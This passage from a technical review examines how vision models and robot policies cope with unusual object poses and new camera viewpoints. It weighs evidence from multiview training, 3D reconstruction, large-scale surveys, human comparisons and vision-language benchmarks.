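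Training on multiview data alone leaves a large gap in performance between familiar and new viewpoints. In *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*, Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026) trained simulated robots on pictures from 10 camera positions and tested them on 15 others in the same range. Averaged over five tasks, a plain policy succeeded 67% of the time from the training positions and 24% from the new ones. The success rate for lifting a block fell only from 97% to 77%, but for putting a pod into a coffee machine it fell from 63% to less than 1%.

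Their own method, VILA, represents the change between two moments instead of the whole scene. Training makes these representations more alike when the robot makes similar movements, whichever camera recorded them. VILA succeeded 71% of the time from the training positions and 42% from the new ones. It did better than the plain policy on all five tasks, but succeeded only 13% of the time on the coffee task.

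Software can also synthesise extra views from existing pictures, which avoids moving the cameras. Jeong and colleagues did this for a real robot arm, with camera shifts of up to 5 degrees and 5 centimetres. From new camera positions, a plain policy trained on the synthesised views succeeded in 3% of pick-and-place trials and in none of the trials that required putting a block in a drawer. VILA, trained on the same views, succeeded in 63% and 85% respectively. Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 trials, but the differences are too large to be chance.

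Explicit 3D structure has worked best so far for large camera moves. *ARGUS* (Sathua, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) uses VGGT, a pretrained 3D vision model, to turn images from two cameras into a point cloud of the scene. It scales the cloud using the known distance between the cameras, then renders it from one fixed viewpoint. The policy always receives this view, so the method is a form of 3D canonicalisation.

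They tested it on a real arm with four tasks, such as stacking blocks and unfolding a towel. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task, with cameras either in fixed places or moved after every demonstration. The tests used five new camera set-ups, with ten trials of each task in each set-up. These are average success rates over the four tasks:

| Method | Cameras moved in training | Cameras fixed in training |
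| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain policy | 20.5% | 14% |
| Camera position as an extra input | 15% | not tested |
| Synthesised views | not tested | 16.5% |
| Rebuilt 3D scene (ARGUS) | 66.5% | 72% |

Moving the cameras during training helped the plain policy only on the towel task, and its success on the other three tasks stayed the same or fell. When trained with fixed cameras, the plain policy succeeded in 57.5% of trials in the set-up nearest the training positions and in none at the three farthest. ARGUS succeeded in 60% of trials at the last of those three. This was a difficult test for the synthesised views, because the method used to make them was originally meant for camera moves of up to 45 degrees and some moves here were about 135 degrees.

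Simulated tests in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning the OpenVLA-OFT policy on a large multiview dataset raised its average success rate from new camera viewpoints from 50.3% to 65.2%, although it got worse on two of the four groups of tasks. Two policies that used VGGT's 3D-aware features reached 77.9% and 82.6%. The multiview policy and the weaker 3D-aware policy both scored 88% when the camera moved slightly, but 42% and 71% respectively when it moved a lot.

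A simpler option may be to show the robot each task once from the new camera position. Li and colleagues gave π0.5, a large pretrained policy, one demonstration per task from the new view and adjusted only small matrices in its image encoder. Its success rate rose from 48.5% to 90.8%. When they instead learned only a scale and a shift for each of the encoder's 2,048 output features, it rose to 87.1%. They conclude that the policy's ability to act was intact and that the new view had mainly distorted its visual features. But this method adapts the policy to one known camera position, so it would need new demonstrations whenever the camera moved.

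ARGUS needs no new demonstrations, but it requires two cameras in known positions and adds about half a second to each decision. It also does poorly with small objects such as buttons. The rebuilt scene shifts slightly from one moment to the next and has holes wherever neither camera could see a surface.

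## Surveys of trained models and comparisons with people

The models that best recognize objects in unusual poses are large and were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images. Few are known to have had special training for pose, so scale may have done more to close the pose gap than any of the three remedies.

Surveys of existing models show which ones have small pose gaps, but rarely why. Newer models usually have more parameters, more training pictures and a better training recipe. Changing one of these at a time would be very expensive for models this large, and companies often don't say what they trained on.

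### Thirty-eight networks on ObjectPose

Abbas and Deny ran the broadest survey, using the ObjectPose test they had built. It covered 38 networks with 22 million to 645 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 3.6 billion images. The test has 17 rendered objects, including a forklift, a cannon and a park bench. Abbas and Deny turned each object through a full circle in steps of 2 degrees, in three ways, and put every view on three backgrounds (two suitable scenes and plain grey). That makes 27,540 images, and the 1,683 within 10 degrees of upright count as usual poses.

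Every network was less accurate on the unusual poses. The drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaged 29.5. Accuracy was lowest when the object was rotated by about 90 degrees.

The choice of objects and rotations probably made these drops larger. Abbas and Deny started with about 30 objects and kept only those that ResNet-50 recognized in more than 90% of upright views. This filter is sensible, because an error on a rotated object can't be attributed to pose if the network also fails on upright views, but a high starting score leaves more room to fall. They also skipped rotations that produce ordinary views, such as turning a truck about its vertical axis. The 29.5 points are therefore the average loss for easy objects in strange poses. The ranking of the networks is more reliable than the size of the drops, since all of them were tested on the same images.

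The drop was much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a set of videos that circle real objects, and on ordinary photographs of the same ten classes. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on the frames on average, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. But CO3D has few toppled objects or views from below, because the people filming walked around objects that mostly stood upright.

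Networks also do worse when difficulties are combined. When Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes at once, accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 percentage points. When they also made the objects smaller, the best network was right only 75% of the time. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on turned objects by the accuracy on small ones gave a good prediction of the accuracy on objects that were both. For example, a network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 90% of small ones should be right on about 72% of small, turned objects.

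### Noisy Student and SWAG

The network with the smallest drop was the larger of two trained with Noisy Student. In this method, one network labels images, here 300 million, and another trains on distorted versions of them with those labels. The distortions include in-plane rotation, so this is a rare case of rotation augmentation at very large scale.

Abbas and Deny turned either the whole picture or only the object, in plane or out of plane. The Noisy Student networks were very robust when the whole picture turned, which they had been trained on. They were less robust when the object turned in front of an upright background, even in plane, where the object's outline is the same as in the turned picture. Rotation augmentation seems to have made them better at handling turned photographs than turned objects. Turned objects in upright scenes, such as a mug lying on its side in a kitchen, are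 the more common problem.

Augmentation may not be the whole explanation. SWAG, a group of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags as labels, used only crops and flips in training, but it also did better when the background turned with the object. Weaker networks did worse when the background turned. Abbas and Deny suggest that an upright background gives the weaker networks useful information, while the mismatch between object and background interferes with recognition in the strongest ones. In support of this, replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised the accuracy of the strongest networks and lowered that of most others.

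SWAG did not beat the best Noisy Student network, despite having 12 times as many training images and, in two of its three versions, more parameters. Abbas and Deny mention SWAG's lack of rotation augmentation as a possible reason. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in architecture, image source and labeling method. SWAG's strong result still shows that a network can do well on ObjectPose without rotation augmentation.

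The two Noisy Student networks allow a cleaner comparison because they were trained with the same method on the same 300 million images. The network with 480 million parameters came first in the survey, while the one with 66 million did only about as well as many networks trained on 14 million images. Neither the images nor the rotations were enough without a large network. The survey has no pair of networks that differ only in rotation augmentation.

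Abbas and Deny gave CLIP class descriptions containing words such as "upside-down". This slightly improved its accuracy on unusual poses, but on upright objects CLIP was less accurate than with its standard set of descriptions.

### People and machines on the same pictures

A model's lower accuracy on turned objects than on upright ones is a machine failure only if a person could recognize the turned objects. Ollikka and Abbas checked this by giving people and models the same task. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds in 147 images, 51 upright and 96 turned. People and models chose between two names for each object, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

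| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| SWAG | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of five vision-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
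| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

SWAG was the best of the vision-only networks, with an accuracy of 70.1%. A viewer that recognizes a share $k$ of the objects and guesses evenly between the two names for the rest has an accuracy of $k + (1-k)/2$, which would mean SWAG recognized only about 40% of the turned objects. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the wrong name was often tempting and guesses would then be right less than half the time. Claude 3 Opus could score below 50% because any reply other than the two names counted as wrong.

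Ollikka and Abbas used the larger Noisy Student network to choose the pictures from 180 random rotations of each object, so the pictures were not a fair sample of poses. The network had recognized the object in 51 of the turned pictures and failed in the other 45, where its wrong answer was used as the incorrect option. Networks tend to share mistakes, so this makes the test harder for other networks than for people. The vision-only networks averaged 80.0% on the pictures that Noisy Student got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong, while people did about equally well on both.

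The bias is too small to explain the gap. If Noisy Student fails on about one random pose in seven, roughly the rate that Ollikka and Abbas assume, weighting the two scores accordingly gives the vision-only networks about 76% on random poses, still far below people. Even on the pictures that Noisy Student got right, which should favour networks, SWAG scored 82% and people almost 100%.

People needed time to do this well. With no time limit, they took about two seconds per picture. In the timed versions, a flickering pattern replaced the picture after 40 or 150 milliseconds to interrupt further processing. When people saw the picture for only 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate on turned objects as the vision-only networks.

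They made different mistakes, however. Ollikka and Abbas measured this with a score called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time should agree on 58% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 79%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Networks were significantly more consistent with each other than with people. For example, networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches. Most people saw from the overall shape that it wasn't a matchstick.

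Ollikka and Abbas think the extra time lets the brain pass information back and forth between its visual areas, or collect more evidence before deciding. The vision-only networks do a fixed amount of computation for every picture. If they are right, that is a reason to prefer methods that do more computation on hard pictures, such as FoCAL's search over candidate views. But the experiment doesn't show which mental process people used.

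### What Gemini's score can show

Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about one picture of human accuracy, which shows that a machine can recognize most of these objects from a single picture.

This result is of almost no help in working out how to build such a machine. Google hasn't disclosed enough about the training data to tell whether Gemini trained on rotated images, on many views of the same objects, or simply on a lot of pictures. Ollikka and Abbas also raise the possibility of contamination, because the 3D models they used were available online. Gemini may also benefit from reading the two names before answering, because it can check whether each one fits the picture, as people can, while a vision-only network just compares two of its 1,000 output scores. But GPT-4o and the Claude models were also given the names and did worse, so reading the names isn't enough.

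The wording of the question also matters. When Ollikka and Abbas rephrased it, Gemini's accuracy on the harder turned pictures fell from 95% to 91%, a difference of about two pictures out of 45. New 3D objects that have never been online would make a better test than more versions of the question.

### ObjectNet scores since 2019

Much of the original gap of 40 to 45 points between accuracy on ImageNet and ObjectNet has closed. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents Meta's family of CLIP-style models, reports 85.8% on ObjectNet for a development version and up to 87.7% after further training on captioned videos. People scored about 95%, according to a preliminary figure.

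The video-trained model scored 83.7% on ImageNet, less than on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet score covers only the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, and choosing among 113 names is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the difference isn't evidence that odd poses have become easier than ordinary ones.

Other kinds of training have also produced high scores on ObjectNet. *DINOv3* (2025) lists 74.3% for a network with 22 billion parameters that learned from billions of labelled images. The paper's own model, also called DINOv3, learned from images without labels or captions. With a simple classifier trained on top, it scored 13 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, and slightly lower than Perception Encoder.

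Perception Encoder's training recipe is the best evidence that none of the three remedies was necessary for this progress. Its developers started from a standard CLIP model trained on 2.3 billion captioned images and changed one thing at a time, such as the number of examples compared at once or the image resolution. Adding heavy cropping, random brightness and colour changes, and left-right flips raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. The listed changes do not include rotation. By comparison, VIAT's search for the worst views added 1.5 points to a much weaker network. Longer training and larger models also helped, and ObjectNet accuracy rose more with model size under the new recipe than under the old one.

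The videos are a partial exception. In this stage, the model averages its features over eight frames of a clip and matches the average to a caption. A clip of someone picking up a mug may show the mug from several sides under one caption, which amounts to unplanned multiview training. Adding 17 million videos raised ObjectNet accuracy by 1.1 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 or less. The larger gain on ObjectNet is consistent with the extra views helping, but it could also come from training on motion blur, clutter and poor lighting, which are common in ObjectNet too.

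### Recognition without matching features

A model can do well on ObjectNet even if its features change with the viewpoint. *DINOv3* includes a test in which a model must find the same point on an object in two photographs taken from different directions. DINOv3 found 64.4% of the points and SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model, found 49.4%. The main version of Perception Encoder was the strongest on ObjectNet but found 39.9% of the points, the lowest score of the eight models tested.

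The segmentation test in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* gave a similar result. A model labels each patch of a new photograph by looking up the 30 most similar patches in the reference photographs. In the easiest version, the new viewpoint is at most 15 degrees from a reference, and in the hardest it can be 90 degrees away. From the easiest version to the hardest, DINOv3's overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.81 to 0.77. Two models trained on captions, SigLIP 2 and TIPS, fell from 0.56 to 0.48 and from 0.67 to 0.46. Accuracy fell fastest over the first small changes in viewpoint.

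SigLIP 2's low score even in the easiest version suggests that its features are poor at locating parts in general. It can still name objects well, perhaps because captions use the same word for a mug seen from the side or from below, without requiring the model to represent the handle the same way in both views. Similarly, the networks in Cooper and colleagues' rendered-aeroplane experiments seemed to learn different views of an object separately. A model that learns this way should do well on classes that the web shows from many sides and worse on rarely photographed ones. ObjectNet can't test this well because it contains common household objects.

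### Tests of vision-language models

Newer studies test vision-language models on digitally altered pictures. *V²R-Bench* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on objects with changed position, size, orientation or surroundings. GPT-4o named 29.8% of objects correctly when their orientation varied, and many open models scored under 10%.

These low scores don't measure a pose gap. GPT-4o scored about the same when position (31.5%) or size (31.9%) varied, so the task was hard for some reason other than orientation. Fan and colleagues also report a robustness score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the versions of a picture. One version of LLaVA got a perfect robustness score for orientation while correctly naming 1.9% of the objects, because it was wrong nearly every time. This is an extreme case of the problem with small pose gaps described in the first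 section.

Fan and colleagues found that training on more varied pictures helped little, and concluded that the architecture is at fault. They also say their training set was probably too small to cover the variations, which would explain the result equally well.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) also reports accuracy on the unaltered pictures, which makes its results easier to interpret. It covers 11 open models from four families and 49 kinds of change to the pictures. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, nine of the models averaged about 88% on the originals. Flipping the pictures upside down lowered this average by 10.3 points, and flipping them left to right lowered it by 6.9.

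An upside-down flip is the same as a half turn plus a left-right flip. If the two effects simply add, the half turn accounts for only about 3 of the 10.3 points and the mirroring for the rest. Mirroring hurts partly because it makes writing hard to read and can change the right answer to a question about left and right. Rotation wasn't among the five most harmful changes for any model on MMBench, at any of the three strengths. Enlarging a low-quality copy of the picture did far more damage, up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues found no simple relation between robustness and model size, but they tested only models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones.

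Both tests alter flat pictures, so neither shows objects from a new side. They also leave out the newest models. *AdaLoop* (2026) offers a rough comparison of those on 24 visual tasks, including folding, transformations and 3D views. On versions of the tasks that differed from the training examples, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6%, Gemini 4 Argon 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 48.7%. The tasks are puzzles and don't involve naming objects, but the scores differ enough that a result for one company's model may not hold for another's.

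### Naming an object and reporting its orientation

Several recent tests that seem to show pose failures measure whether a model can identify which way an object faces or how far it has turned. A model can fail these tests even if it always recognizes the object, and a perfectly invariant classifier would have to fail, because its output is the same for every orientation.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested 12 vision-language models on pairs of pictures of the same product, turned about its vertical axis. The models were 87.8% accurate at detecting whether the product had turned. They averaged 40.5% at classifying the turn as small, medium or large, where guessing gives 33.3%. GPT-5.4 did best on that task, with 53.1%, and people scored 88.9%.

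When Wang and colleagues asked three open models for the exact angle, the models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, and they did the same when the pictures were removed. The models' internal features did contain rough information about the angle, since a simple classifier using those features was better than the models' own answers at judging whether the angle was small, medium or large. Giving three models such information as text raised their average score over eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

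Other tests agree that this ability is weak:

- Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, asked 24 models 33,656 questions about orientation. The best scores were 54.2% on rough judgments and 45.0% on precise ones.
- Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SpinBench*, found poor understanding of rotation across 43 models, with some improvement in larger ones. People scored 91.2%.
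- *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) presents a model built to report orientation. After a quarter turn of the picture, its answer was within 15 degrees of the truth only 0.05% of the time.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) shows the difference between seeing and predicting most clearly. Its models could recognize a picture turned upside down, but they couldn't predict from the original alone what it would look like after the turn. So they don't seem to recognize turned pictures by internally rotating them back.

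These failures matter in practice because a robot that has to grip a mug by the handle must determine where the handle points. But they aren't evidence that the robot would fail to recognize the mug, and rotation augmentation with unchanged labels can't be expected to fix them.

### How much of the progress came from scale

Scale and better general training are the most likely explanation for most of the rise in ObjectNet scores from far below ImageNet accuracy to nearly 88%. The best-documented recipe behind a top score includes no rotation augmentation, equivariant layers or deliberate multiview training. None of these methods has produced a comparable rise on ObjectNet. On other photographs of unusual poses, Omniview-Tuning helped only about as much as starting from a better pretrained model.

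The evidence is weaker for pose alone, because ObjectNet also tests clutter and strange rooms, and Perception Encoder's developers don't report separate scores for each rotation. More data has sometimes helped much less on rendered objects. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues found that pretraining CLIP on five times as many images made no difference to its accuracy on varied poses.

The two-choice test seems to contradict the scale explanation. Ollikka and Abbas found that training-set size made little difference among its five vision-only networks, which had trained on between 1 million and 3.6 billion images. But nearly half of their turned pictures were ones that a very strong network had already misclassified, and using them probably hid some of the differences between good and mediocre networks. ObjectPose didn't select its poses this way, and the networks trained on the most data did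 best on it, except for CLIP, which wasn't fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes.

Scale may also help in the same way as multiview training, by showing the model objects in unusual poses. Perception Encoder's final version was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images. If one in a thousand shows an object in an unusual pose, which is a guess, that is 5.4 million images, more than the multiview set built for Omniview-Tuning. Even a tenth of that rate would still give 540,000. Web images would also spread those poses over far more classes, which is important because robustness to out-of-plane rotation transfers poorly between classes.

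None of these surveys tested this by removing the unusual poses from a very large training set and training the same model again. If its accuracy on turned objects fell sharply, varied views would explain its earlier success, and collecting them on purpose might be much cheaper than collecting billions of ordinary pictures. If accuracy barely changed, general visual skill would be the better explanation.

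The surveys also provide no evidence against equivariant networks, because none of the 38 networks in ObjectPose had rotation symmetry built in, and neither did the five vision-only networks that Ollikka and Abbas compared with people. An equivariant network trained on billions of captioned images might well do better than an ordinary one on rotated photographs, but there is no mathematical reason to expect the same improvement on a photograph of a mug taken from below.
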